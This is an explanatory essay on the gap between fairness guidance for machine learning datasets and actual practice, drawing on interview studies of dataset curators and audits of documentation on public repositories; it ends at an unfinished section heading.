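# Why fairness guidance for datasets is hard to put into practice

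## What fairness guidance asks of people who build datasets

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or medical records, that developers use to train or test a model. When the examples leave some people out or describe them badly, the model tends to work worse for those people. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a test of three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to a third of the time. Researchers have since published many principles, checklists, question lists and documentation templates to help people build datasets that avoid such failures.

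Within two years of the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, academics were releasing datasets with datasheets, and Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun internal pilots. Yet studies keep finding that practitioners follow guidance on datasets only in part or not at all. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) surveyed public dataset pages and found them most complete on what a dataset is for and least complete on how its makers collected and processed the data. For *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed people who had made well-known datasets. A creator of the satellite-image collection WorldStrat told them that "there's no real guidelines" for the hard parts of the job, even though the WorldStrat team had written a long datasheet. Ignorance of the literature therefore doesn't fully explain the problem, because some people know the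 advice, follow part of it, and still feel that they are improvising.

### How a dataset is made

Suppose a team needs a set of face photographs to test a recognition system, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. The team wants to know whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Google, divides the work of building a dataset into five phases taken from software engineering.

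In the requirements phase, the team decides what the photographs are for and what "fair" will mean. For example, it decides whether the system should err equally often for every age group, for every skin tone, or for every combination of the two. In the design phase, the team uses these decisions to choose which attributes to record, which categories to use within each, and whether to take pictures from the web or recruit volunteers.

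Implementation covers collection and annotation. Volunteers send in photographs, and annotators label each one for things like head pose and lighting. The annotators often work for a vendor, a company that collects or labels data for others. In the evaluation phase, which Hutchinson and colleagues call testing, the team checks the dataset against its requirements and looks for misleading patterns. For example, if most of the older volunteers took their pictures indoors, a system that makes more errors in dim light will seem to make more errors because of age. Maintenance starts once the dataset is in use. Someone has to correct labels, delete the photographs of people who change their minds about taking part, and eventually retire the dataset.

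Hutchinson and colleagues draw the phases as a cycle because teams rarely complete them in order. If testing shows that a dataset includes too few older women, the team returns to collection, or to an earlier phase if it never specified how many it needed.

### Three ways for a dataset to be fair

Curators, the people who design or build datasets, define a fair dataset in different ways. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) sorts the definitions that curators gave in interviews into composition, process and release. A face dataset, for example, has a fair composition if it represents the people on whom the system will be used. Its process is fair if the team treats and pays the photographed people and the annotators properly, and if the curators get credit for their work. Its release is fair if outsiders can obtain the data and see how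 the team made it.

A dataset can succeed at one of these and still fail at the others. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Sony AI, describes an effort to correct racial bias in data by soliciting homeless people of colour. This may well have improved the data's composition, but the people solicited were badly placed to refuse. FairFace is one of the few face datasets whose makers had fairness in mind from the start, but they took the photographs from the web and did not disclose who assigned a race to each face.

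Orr and Crawford describe a case of the opposite failure. The makers of a dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture recruited and filmed their own participants, which is a much better process than scraping. Most of the people they could get were students in their early twenties from their own computer science department, and only a quarter were women. The team lacked the resources to keep recruiting. An off-the-shelf program for estimating body posture then did worse on the women in the footage than on the men. The team suspected, probably correctly, that the fault lay in the program's training data, but a test set with so few women also makes the problem hard to measure.

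Releasing a dataset openly can itself cause harm. The makers of YFCC100M collected 100 million items from the photo site Flickr and released them for others to use. Others built further datasets from them, including MegaFace, which companies and law enforcement agencies used to improve facial recognition. One of YFCC100M's creators told Orr and Crawford that the team had dealt with privacy only as a legal matter. Julien Cornebise, of the WorldStrat team, had earlier worked on a dataset of satellite images of destroyed villages and refugee camps in Darfur. Its makers never released it because they feared "painting a target on the villages".

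A single decision can help one kind of fairness and damage another. Some dataset creators publish links to images instead of the images, so that people can still take their own pictures down. But links stop working, and curators interviewed by Zhao and colleagues pointed out that a balanced dataset can become unbalanced as its items disappear.

### Where the guidance comes from

In the best-known proposal, Gebru and colleagues recommend that every dataset come with a document answering about fifty questions on its motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet describing its properties and limits. The researchers revised the questions over about a year, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies try them. The teams tended to skip a separate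 section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, wrote a narrower template for collections of speech and text. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, drew on the work of archivists, who have collected records of human lives for far longer than computer scientists have, and called more for new institutions than for new forms to fill in. Andrews and colleagues cover only images of people in datasets used for testing, so their advice fits the face example most closely.

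Orr and Crawford collected advice from 18 dataset creators and summarized it in seven recommendations: diversify and audit the data; strive for quality; start early and iterate; document openly and admit limitations; design for particular users and try to prevent misuse; address privacy and consent; and make the dataset you need instead of settling for an existing one.

Hutchinson and colleagues attach a written account, with a named owner, to each of their five phases.

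| Phase | Document | One question it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements specification | "What are its intended uses?" |
| Design | Design document | "What tradeoffs & assumptions are being made?" |
| Implementation | Implementation diary | "Why were they done this way?" |
| Testing | Testing report | "Is the dataset safe to use?" |
| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | "How will errors be fixed?" |

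### Before collection

Much of the guidance applies before anyone has taken a photograph, because some mistakes, such as failing to ask for consent beforehand, can't be corrected later the way a poor description can.

Under the requirements template of Hutchinson and colleagues, the team building the face set has to "describe who should be represented and in what numbers". The template also has spaces for unintended uses, the stakeholders consulted and how the team settled their conflicting needs. Before any of this, the team has to ask whether data is the right answer to the problem.

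Jo and Gebru want dataset builders to publish a mission statement, as archives do. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe, for instance, documents women's lives, and its archivists seek out material for that purpose. Jo and Gebru call this "interventionist" collection and place it at the opposite end of a scale from "laissez-faire" collection, which means crawling whatever is on the web. They accept that the interventionist approach costs more and takes longer, but they argue that if a team starts from what is easy to download, whom the dataset represents depends on what happens to be online.

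Andrews and colleagues ask for a similar purpose statement, setting out the motive, the desired composition, the permitted uses and the intended users. They distrust documentation written after collection, since a team can bend its account to fit whatever it collected. This criticism applies only partly to datasheets. Gebru and colleagues tell creators to read every question before collecting anything, and to change their plans if the questions expose a problem. But creators still answer the questions on composition and collection later, and outsiders can't tell whether they read them beforehand. Andrews and colleagues would address this by having reviewers judge the purpose statement in advance, as some journals do with "registered reports", where editors accept a study based on its plan.

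The creators in Orr and Crawford's study put somewhat less weight on planning ahead. José Camacho-Collados, who built two language datasets, recommended "getting your hands dirty from the beginning", because the real difficulties show up only during the work and the first version is almost never the last. But Hutchinson and colleagues list the urge to "jump in" before the requirements are complete as a hazard. A small pilot collection might satisfy both, but neither document makes clear how much a curator should settle in advance.

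### During collection and annotation

Consent is the most demanding item. Andrews and colleagues want explicit, informed consent from every identifiable person in the pictures, given on a plain-language form, with a simple way to withdraw later. For children, they ask for both the guardian's consent and the child's agreement, and a child's refusal overrides the guardian's consent. They also warn curators against the popular shortcut of relying on a Creative Commons licence for a Flickr photograph. The licence waives some of the photographer's copyright, but European data protection law and the Illinois law on biometric data still require consent from the person whose face is shown.

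Several dataset creators in Orr and Crawford's study took scraping as given and recommended doing it politely, by obeying websites' instructions for crawlers, identifying the crawler, and honouring removal requests. These practices are considerate, but they put the burden on people who may not know they are in a dataset. Andrews and colleagues make this objection to FFHQ, a face dataset whose makers never sought consent but do offer an opt-out.

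Andrews and colleagues want the people photographed to report their own exact age at the time of the picture, their pronouns if they wish, and their ancestry by world region instead of race, since racial categories differ between countries and change over decades. They also want datasets to include skin colour, hair type and similar visible traits, along with camera and lighting details. A person may choose several identities, and may choose different ones for different photographs.

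Annotators' backgrounds also affect what they see in the data. Bender and Friedman ask for annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, and for nearly the same details about the speakers whose words are in the data. They concede that these details can identify people in a small group, and suggest giving ranges or asking permission to publish.

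Some fairness guidance asks dataset builders to disclose how they paid workers, while other guidance sets a standard for pay. A datasheet includes the question of who took part in collection and "how were they compensated". Andrews and colleagues call for more than the minimum wage where the worker lives, adjusted for the difficulty of the task. This difference between disclosure and standards runs through the whole literature. A team could answer every question in a datasheet truthfully, report that it sought no consent and paid very little, and have a complete datasheet for an unfair dataset. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias or harm.

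Jo and Gebru propose giving some of these decisions to the people represented in the data. Their example is Mukurtu, a system in which indigenous communities upload their own material, describe it in their own vocabulary and set the rules for who may see it. For everything else, they recommend that several people review what goes in and record what they reject and why, as archivists do.

### After collection

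Once the photographs are collected, Hutchinson and colleagues want the team to treat the dataset as "guilty until proven innocent". Requirements testing checks the dataset against the specification, ideally with a pass-or-fail test, such as whether it includes the number of older women the team asked for. In adversarial testing, someone acts as an attacker and looks for ways the data could do harm, such as by leaking private details or containing correlations that reflect stereotypes. The dataset creators whom Orr and Crawford interviewed gave similar but less formal advice. Stephen Gould of the IKEA project said to "slice the data up in different ways" and be honest about the result, and others stressed looking through the items by hand.

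The questions that most readers associate with fairness guidance come up when the team releases the dataset. For the face set, Gebru and colleagues would ask the team to answer "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" and to say whether the people in it can revoke their consent. They do not want software to fill in the answers, because the purpose is to make the team reflect. Bender and Friedman also want people who only use a dataset to include a summary of 60 to 100 words, with a pointer to the full statement, in any paper about a system they train or test on it.

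Maintaining a dataset takes money as well as paperwork. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither pay to maintain it nor accept the risks of neglecting it. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that a set of 62,000 crowdsourced pictures of objects, with no personal information in them, cost $1.08 per image, and they doubt that their recommendations will work for collections of billions.

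### The people who are supposed to follow it

Gebru and colleagues address "dataset creators" and "dataset consumers". Hutchinson and colleagues assume a larger group, with a requirements owner, domain experts, labellers, an adversarial tester, a maintainer and a funder. Jo and Gebru hope for full-time data collectors who belong to a professional body and can lose their membership for breaking its code of conduct.

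The people in Orr and Crawford's study do not fit this description well. Twelve of the 18 worked at universities when they made their datasets, four at non-profit organisations and two at companies. Some did not think of themselves as dataset people. Julian McAuley, who made a widely used collection of Amazon reviews, said of dataset development, "It's just something people do". In a research group of three, one doctoral student may be the requirements owner, the labeller and the adversarial tester. In a company, engineers, product managers, designers and lawyers share the work, and any of them may shape a dataset without having read any fairness guidance.

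### How researchers study these people

Most of what is known about the use of guidance comes from asking practitioners or watching them. Interviews can uncover reasons and workarounds that no published document records, such as the IKEA team's failed search for women to film, but they are poor evidence of how common these are. Orr and Crawford wrote to 47 dataset creators, mostly of heavily cited datasets, and interviewed the 18 who agreed, all in Western countries. Participants could choose to be named, which gives them proper credit but may also make them careful about what they say. The study did not include annotators.

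In surveys, researchers ask many more people the same questions, so they can report proportions, but only on topics they thought to ask about, and people who care about fairness may be more likely to reply. In workshops, practitioners work through a draft checklist or a case together. This brings out disagreements, for example between an engineer and a lawyer, but participants' approval of a checklist is weak evidence that anyone will use it under a deadline. In a think-aloud study, one person talks while working on a task, perhaps with a fairness toolkit (software that compares a model's results between groups). The researcher can then catch misreadings that the person would never report in an interview. However, the task is artificial and usually short, and no manager is waiting for the result.

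Other researchers study published dataset descriptions instead of asking curators about their work. Counting the empty fields in hundreds of descriptions measures practice more reliably than people's recollections do, but it doesn't show why the fields are empty. If the annotators' pay is missing, the curator may never have thought to ask about it, or the vendor may have refused to disclose it.

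## How much of the guidance is followed

A team can fail to follow guidance in at least four ways. The people building the face dataset may never have heard of datasheets, or they may know about them and decide not to write one. They may write one that describes the photographs in detail but leaves out what the annotators earned. Or they may answer every question after collection has ended and release the same dataset they would have released without a datasheet.

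Counting empty fields in dataset documentation shows most clearly when guidance is only partly followed, but not why. Interviews help show whether people don't know the guidance or choose to ignore it, and the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed knew little of the existing guidance. Even fully completed documentation doesn't show whether its questions changed the data. Only an experiment or a before-and-after comparison could show that, and none of the counts below includes one.

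### What public dataset pages contain

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* examined 25 of the most popular datasets from each of four public repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository). It condensed the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets* and similar templates into a list of short items, then checked each dataset's download page for them. Items such as consent counted only for the 38 datasets about people. Very few of the 100 pages had more than half of the items.

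The averages in this table are simple means of the study's item scores, so they are approximate.

| Part of the description | Average | An item often present | An item usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 57% | Past uses and their results (95%) | Uses to avoid (2%) |
| Motivation | 50% | Who made the dataset (86%) | Who funded it (6%) |
| Composition | 29% | What each item in the data is (92%) | Offensive content or biases (3%) |
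| Maintenance | 27% | Who hosts or supports the dataset (84%) | Corrections of errors (0%) |
| Processing | 17% | How the makers cleaned and labelled the data (39%) | Who did this work and for what pay (11%) |
| Collection | 13% | How the makers obtained the data (53%) | Consent of the people in the data (5%) |

The high score for uses is a little misleading, because only two of the 100 pages described uses to avoid. Nearly every page listed tasks people had already used the dataset for, and 62% recommended particular uses.

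The Turin researchers think that dataset pages are written this way because they serve people who want to use the data, who can start without knowing how it was collected. The design of each repository matters at least as much. All the UC Irvine pages and 92% of the Hugging Face pages linked to papers or systems that used the data, while no Kaggle or OpenML page did. Items like this tend to appear where the repository has a field for them, which also explains why maintenance scores varied so much. All 25 Hugging Face pages had information about updates, but none of the OpenML or UC Irvine pages did. A website can record the date of the latest upload automatically, but someone who was there when the data was collected has to record whether the people in the photographs agreed to take part.

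The study probably makes practice look worse than it is, for two reasons. Popular datasets tend to be old, and none of the OpenML or UC Irvine pages had changed since the start of 2021. Some makers may have finished their datasets before the guidance was published, so scores are low partly because nobody went back to add the missing information. The researchers also read only the download pages, so they may have missed facts given in the papers that introduced the datasets.

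### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) used software to examine many more datasets in less detail, covering all 24,065 on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. The site offers uploaders a template called a dataset card, with five sections. Some 58% of the datasets had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, which left 7,433 datasets (31%) with any documentation. These accounted for 95% of all downloads. The share of downloads is probably a better guide to the likely harm than the share of datasets, since an undocumented dataset that nobody uses does little damage.

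Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had content in all five sections. Among those with no downloads, 8% did. The two teams measured different things, which helps explain why the 86% seems inconsistent with the low scores in Turin. The software checked that section titles were present and had something after them, whereas the Turin researchers looked for particular facts. A card can have a section on how the dataset was created and still not mention consent. Hugging Face had also grown nearly tenfold since the Turin team collected its data.

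The section called "Considerations for Using the Data" is the closest to fairness, because it covers social impact, biases and other limitations. In the 100 most downloaded cards it made up 2.1% of the text, against 36% for the general description and 34% for the structure of the data. The makers of popular datasets usually write something about bias and limitations, but they keep it short, and the section averaged 98 words where it existed. The discussion in the paper by Yang and colleagues describes the 2.1% as the share of cards that contain the section, which can't be right if 86% of the top 100 cards fill in every section. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper on extracting dataset descriptions automatically, repeats the error by giving "less than 2%" as a completion rate.

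Yang and colleagues also asked five people to rate 150 randomly chosen cards. The average scores, out of five, were 2.9 for describing the dataset, 1.2 for explaining how its makers had processed the data and 1.1 for guidance on using it. The last score supports the suspicion that readers learn little about how to use a dataset from a list of its past uses.

### Consent, pay and privacy

Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, searched the documentation more thoroughly than either of these teams. They read the papers, datasheets and project websites for 114 datasets that include human voices, such as speech recordings and videos of people talking. This largely answers the objection that the missing facts are published somewhere other than the download page.

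The list has 143 items, grouped into categories, and the scoring was generous. The consent category, for example, includes nine items, and a dataset passed if its documents mentioned any one of them. Still, only one ethical category had a pass rate above half. It covers ownership, licensing and attribution, and a dataset could pass it just by naming a licence. Very few datasets had any information on basic maintenance, such as how to remove a person's record. Only a handful had a record of an independent ethics review, and the makers of those datasets had recorded people directly.

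The results depended heavily on how the makers got their data. Just over half of the crowdsourced datasets came with a statement on whether workers were paid. More than half of the datasets recorded directly from known participants had some information on representation. The documentation of scraped datasets, and of those derived from older datasets, almost never mentioned consent or privacy. Scraping also dominates among datasets of more than 1,000 hours, so the largest collections tend to have the least to report on ethics. Teams that download videos from YouTube usually have no consent forms or payments to document, unlike teams that recruit participants, so their documentation may omit consent because they never sought it.

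*AdaQE-CG* (2026), which introduces a tool for writing documentation automatically, reports that cards for popular datasets are more complete. Cards for datasets with crowdsourced labels are less complete, with a correlation of −0.38. The finding of Hutiri and colleagues about crowdsourcing is compatible with this, because they compared ways of obtaining the recordings and looked specifically at ethical information. *CroissantMiner* cites an analysis in which 40% of dataset papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, addressed ethical concerns.

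Sometimes a reader can't find out which dataset to look up. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examines about 98,000 inventories of AI models' components, generated from the models' public records, and finds that only 39% include any information about datasets. This is a failure by the people who document models and is weak evidence about curators, but it limits how much a careful datasheet can help.

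### A template with nothing to test it on

In *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, Siddik and Pandit (2024) expanded 18 items from *Datasheets for Datasets* into a 55-item template, adding items on kinds of bias, legal risk and compliance with European data protection law. They then searched Kaggle and Hugging Face for health datasets with enough documentation to test the template, and found none. Most lacked even the preliminary information that existing templates cover, and gathering it from papers and reports would have taken too long, so they invented datasets and filled in the template for those.

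This is a weak measurement, because Siddik and Pandit don't say how many datasets they looked at, and their template requires more information than most. But their use of an imaginary dataset to test the template illustrates a difficulty for anyone who writes guidance. The test revealed ambiguous wording, but it couldn't show whether the answers would be available, because the author of an imaginary dataset can answer every question. A real curator may have no record of the patients' ethnicity or may be unable to learn how a hospital obtained consent.

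Citations are also a poor sign of use. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) notes that *Datasheets for Datasets* has more than 2,000 citations, but describes datasheets as loosely structured and inconsistently adopted. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organizations, which concluded that the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

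### What a description can prove

All of these researchers assessed descriptions of datasets, and an incomplete description doesn't prove that the curation was unfair. A laboratory may have paid its participants well and obtained their signed consent without mentioning either on the download page.

A complete description also doesn't prove that the curation was fair. The most complete page in the Turin study was for a collection of more than 300,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and its score doesn't show whether the journalists wanted their articles included. Hutiri and colleagues make the same point about their own method, where a "yes" for consent means that the documents mention it, and an auditor would still have to judge whether people had been free to refuse.

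### What practitioners do when given the questions

Studies of public pages miss the data that companies keep private. Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied 14 practitioners on four teams at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). Twelve of the practitioners chose datasets that the company did not share with outsiders. Two of the researchers had helped write *Datasheets for Datasets*, so they had little reason to exaggerate the trouble people had with it.

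In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed each person about how they documented data. They then sent everyone the full list of 51 questions and a well-made example, and asked them to answer the questions about a dataset they had worked with recently. About two weeks after the first interview, they interviewed everyone again.

The first interviews showed that the teams did document their data, but in wikis, notebooks, slide decks, emails and code comments. Several participants regarded the code itself as the best record. Code is a reasonable record of how someone filtered a dataset, but it doesn't show whether the people in the data agreed to be included. One team had problems after a colleague developed a model with data of unknown origin, so it wrote its own short datasheet covering where data came from.

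Participants mostly liked the questions. They expected the answers to preserve knowledge when colleagues left, help others find datasets, and protect engineers from blame. They didn't mention responsible AI, the company's name for its work on fairness, privacy and safety. Interviewers had to raise the connection, sometimes more than once. Even a participant trained as the team's responsible AI contact named other benefits first.

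Their answers show the same problem. Heger and colleagues conclude that these practitioners were thinking about whether they could use a dataset and much less about whether they should. Asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used, five people gave some version of "no", and others listed only restrictions that came from policies or regulations. Asked whether anything about the dataset could lead to unfair treatment of a group, one participant replied that they "cannot predict the future". Another objected to speculating about harm at all and wanted to record only the approved uses.

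The researchers analysed 11 completed datasheets, and only one had consistently detailed answers. The participant who wrote it spent five to six hours on the exercise, but only one or two of those on the questions. The others took between half an hour and three hours. Many answered the first half of a question and skipped the part that began "please describe". When they didn't know something, they usually left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one person asked a colleague for help. Some of the blanks were reasonable, because ten participants had chosen data that streams in continuously, for which a question like "How many instances are there in total?" has no fixed answer.

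Everyone had the questions in front of them, so ignorance of the guidance can't explain the thin answers. One participant volunteered that data scientists "fall short in terms of documenting known bias in a dataset". But some of the neglect has little to do with fairness. Heger and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of data scientists expected others to reuse their datasets, yet between a quarter and a third did not even label the columns.

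The exercise was unpaid, and no manager had asked for the results. *Datasheets for Datasets* recommends adapting the list of questions to each dataset, but the researchers did not do this, and they left out the advice on when to answer each question. They therefore warn against treating the study as a test of datasheets. Participants also described existing datasets, so questions about consent or representation came too late to change what anyone collected. The study is good evidence that handing people a list of questions isn't enough to produce useful documentation, but it can't show what the same people would do if their employer required documentation and gave them time for it.

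### Where the "documented gaps" come from

Zhao and colleagues refer to "documented gaps between guidance and practice" in the background appendix to their interview study. They cite no source for this phrase, though they cite nine works in the next sentence, which is about barriers to incorporating fairness into practice.

Judging by their titles, only one of the nine studies, the one by Heger and colleagues, is about datasets. Four are about assessing models and finished systems: fairness toolkits, tools for auditing AI, audits that involve users, and how practitioners assess whether an AI system is fair. The other four are about fairness work in companies more broadly: what practitioners in industry need, a checklist designed with them, collaboration between roles, and ways to make companies give responsible AI a higher priority. Titles are only a rough guide, since a study of whole systems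 can include questions about data.

This is good evidence that companies struggle to act on fairness guidance, but much weaker evidence that dataset curators do. An engineer who can't fit a toolkit to a product has a different problem from a doctoral student who can't find enough older women to photograph. Most of the works are about industry, while 23 of the 30 curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed worked at universities. Evidence that people face barriers also doesn't measure how far they fall short of the guidance.

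Zhao and colleagues cite the Turin study to support the point that machine learning researchers value work on models more than work on data, but they don't use its measurement of dataset documentation. Together with the counts by Yang and colleagues and by Hutiri and colleagues, that measurement is solid evidence that the descriptions of most public datasets lack much of what the guidance asks for, especially on consent, pay and the limits of the data. The evidence is weaker on how curators treat people and choose what to collect. None of these researchers inspected consent forms or pay records, so the evidence there is mostly what curators left out of the descriptions and what they say in interviews.

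## What thirty dataset curators said stood in their way

Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset with fairness in mind and asked what had made the work difficult. Their study is the most direct one of why curators fall short of their goals.

### Who took part

The interviews ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The team first approached creators of public datasets, then recruited through social media, mailing lists and participants' suggestions. Of the 204 people contacted, 95 never answered, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify.

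Twenty-three of the 30 participants worked at universities and only four in industry. Thirteen were graduate students and six were postdoctoral researchers, so most participants probably controlled little money. Nineteen were in Northern America, eight in Europe, and one each in Latin America and the Caribbean, Western Africa, and Southern Asia. About half had built language datasets, and most of the others had worked with images.

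The interviewers asked participants for their own definitions of fairness, then had them describe how they had made a dataset and where they had run into trouble. They also asked participants to recount a time when they had sacrificed something for fairness, or fairness for something else. That question is useful because it is hard to answer with a general complaint.

Sony funded the work and employed three of the eight authors. Only team members at Arizona State University recruited and interviewed people, and they removed names, institutions and dataset titles before anyone else saw the transcripts. The participants therefore appear in the paper as P1 to P30.

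Four authors labelled the same interview by theme, compared results, repeated this with a second interview and then divided up the other 28. They call the analysis inductive, meaning that the themes should come from what the interviewees said, but they started from a list of themes in earlier literature on fair data collection and based their questions on that literature too. This makes the study better at illustrating known obstacles than at showing independently that they are the important ones.

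### Deciding what to build

Zhao and colleagues sort the obstacles into the five phases that Hutchinson and colleagues described. In the requirements phase, the main difficulty was dataset size. A curator can inspect a small dataset, but may find that nobody wants to train a model on it. P13, who built image datasets in industry, doubted that people would openly use fair datasets for training unless they were very large. P18 pointed out that with a billion face images, there is no way to find each person and ask permission. P12 and P13 leaned towards smaller datasets meant only for testing. A small test set can reveal that a system fails older women, but it doesn't change the system's training data.

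The same pressure affects people who didn't set out to build fair datasets. In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) reported further on their interviews with dataset creators. Julian McAuley had begun the Amazon reviews collection by wondering how big a dataset of its kind could be. A creator of C4, a large collection of web text, said that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit, especially via manual means".

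Software can now do part of that audit. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of about 200 million people detected in 400 million web images. Men, and people the classifier perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, were disproportionately associated with crime-related content. So it is now possible to check the composition of even a very large dataset. But these labels came four years after the dataset, even two human annotators often disagreed about race or ethnicity, and software can't obtain consent from the people in the pictures.

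Participants also had to choose what "fair" would mean, and nearly all said it depends on context. P2 noted that race works differently in South Asia than in the United States, so a curator there can't simply adopt American categories. P18 described the choice as a trade-off, since no single dataset can be completely diverse in race, geography and time of day.

### Choosing categories and sources

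In the design phase, curators often settled for categories they thought too coarse. P18 sorted images by geography using labels such as the United States and Asia, despite knowing how much each region varies. P1 and P5 objected that their medical data recorded gender only as male or female, but they could not recover identities that hospitals had not recorded. P2 wanted the finest categories possible but lacked the time and data to use them.

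Sometimes the available data determined a project's scope. P3 wanted to cover several languages but ended up with Spanish and Arabic, because there was no training data for the others. P25's source prohibited scraping and had no interface for automatic downloads, so P25 spent two years collecting the data by hand, "clicking and clicking". Few curators can spend two years on this, so the more usual result is probably a smaller dataset, or one scraped from a source with looser rules.

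### Finding data and people

P18 found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but had trouble finding any from the Middle East and Africa. P12 noticed that most pictures of stoves online come from shops, so the stoves are clean and new. A model trained on them may do badly in an ordinary kitchen, even if every country is represented.

Curators can ask people to photograph their own kitchens, but P12 found it hard to reach people in very small regions, and said that a team might have to give them smartphones first and hire more staff there. Some researchers suggest filling the gaps with synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples. Participants were sceptical. P19 objected that synthetic examples still come from the same underlying distribution as the data that was lacking.

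Annotators were also hard to find. P1 offered $75 or $100 an hour for medical experts to label radiology data and still struggled to recruit them. P22 wanted local experts to label building styles, because people who know the architecture label it better. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes a similar shortage of annotators for stuttered speech and sign language data, where the labellers are often crowd workers who don't know the communities concerned.

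P2 wanted a varied group of annotators because studies suggest that annotators' politics and backgrounds affect what they label as hate speech. But in some countries it may be illegal to ask about the relevant attributes. Bender and Friedman's template calls for this kind of information, so a curator who can't legally collect it can't complete the template.

Vendors made it harder still to learn about annotators. P12 believed that the vendor had paid fairly, with rates adjusted by country, but could not get the figures because they were confidential. P6 found that a vendor's platform made it difficult to ask workers for feedback. Some curators don't know what the workers earned, which is one reason so few dataset pages mention pay. Some practitioners have begun developing internal guidelines on annotators' pay, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026),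 a review of earlier studies, but such guidelines will do little where the vendor keeps its rates secret.

Translation is another obstacle. Some of P3's team did not speak Spanish fluently, so the translators ended up deciding what the categories meant. A bad translation of a consent form is more serious, since it can leave people agreeing to something they didn't understand.

### Checking the data

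Standard quality checks can work against fairness. Suppose five annotators judge whether a comment is offensive. Curators usually keep the label that most annotators chose, report how often the annotators agreed, and treat high agreement as a sign of good data. But if a curator recruited people from different backgrounds to record their disagreements, keeping only the majority label discards those disagreements. P24 said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. Reviewers of a paper about the dataset may still ask for an agreement score and treat a low one as a weakness.

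Filters cause similar problems. P14 described quality filters that remove African American and Hispanic American vernacular because it doesn't look like standard English. Orr and Crawford report that this happened with C4, whose creators filtered out pages using a public list of obscene words. They left the list unchanged because they didn't want to impose their own beliefs about what was bad, so whoever wrote the list decided instead. The filter, which one of the creators later called "very poor and boneheaded", disproportionately removed health information for LGBTQ people and text in marginalised dialects of English.

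Even a curator who avoids these traps may be unable to prove it. Researchers normally show a dataset's value by comparing it with an established one. P12 had built a geographically diverse dataset because none existed, so there was nothing suitable to compare it with. Other participants doubted that anyone can measure fairness. P28 said that whatever measure a curator provides, "you're probably overlooking something".

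### After release

Curators have little idea who uses their data. Most count citations, but P2 could not tell which papers had used the dataset and which had only discussed its ideas. P6 discovered one unintended use by luck, when a researcher wrote to ask about some confusing results. A datasheet can list uses to avoid, but its author may never find out someone ignored the list. Nagel, who works on the web archive Common Crawl, told Orr and Crawford there was "no practical way to enforce our terms of use".

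P1, P8 and P30 also raised the problem of broken links. Lost items are harder to replace in a carefully balanced dataset, because each replacement has to come from the right group.

### Five levels of constraint

Many obstacles affect more than one phase. A shortage of money, for example, affects recruitment at the start and the repair of broken links years later. Zhao and colleagues arrange such obstacles in five nested levels, following the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's model of how surroundings shape human development.

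| Level | What it covers | Obstacles participants described |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Curators, data workers and people in the data | Personal perspectives that shape decisions unnoticed |
| Discipline | The norms of a research field | Little credit for datasets; little knowledge of guidance; responsibility left to those who already care |
| Organisation | Universities, companies and other employers | Too little money, time and staff; fairness as marketing |
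| Regulation | Laws and policies on data | Laws that differ by country; fear of breaking them; little legal knowledge |
| Society and politics | Wider ideas and inequalities | Disputed ideas of fairness; a world too complex for categories; unequal power |

The model is useful because a constraint at one level often looks like a decision at another. P11 said that scraping may be the most efficient way to build a dataset, while collecting diverse data ethically is "really hard and really expensive". P24 found it difficult to persuade anyone to spend thousands on a set of recordings. If a doctoral student then scrapes the recordings from the web, the choice looks like an individual failure to follow the guidance on consent, because nothing in the dataset shows that a funder refused to pay for them.

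Customers also influence curators' work. P22, who works in industry, described "fighting" clients who saw no reason to care about a model's performance for the last 1% of their users. A curator can know which groups are missing and still have no budget to include them. P22 was also scathing about large companies' public commitments, and thought many did responsible AI for marketing and dropped it when something new came along.

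Curators can discover legal barriers after they have finished the work. P5 helped build a clinical dataset, then learned that French privacy law did not permit its release. A legal check at the start would have helped, but P5 would have had to know that one was needed.

The individual level is the hardest to study, because people can't easily report influences they don't notice. P24 called these "this stuff we swim in". Zhao and colleagues give fewer concrete cases at this level than at any other, but that may be due more to the limits of interviews than to how much personal perspective matters.

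### How one decision involves all five levels

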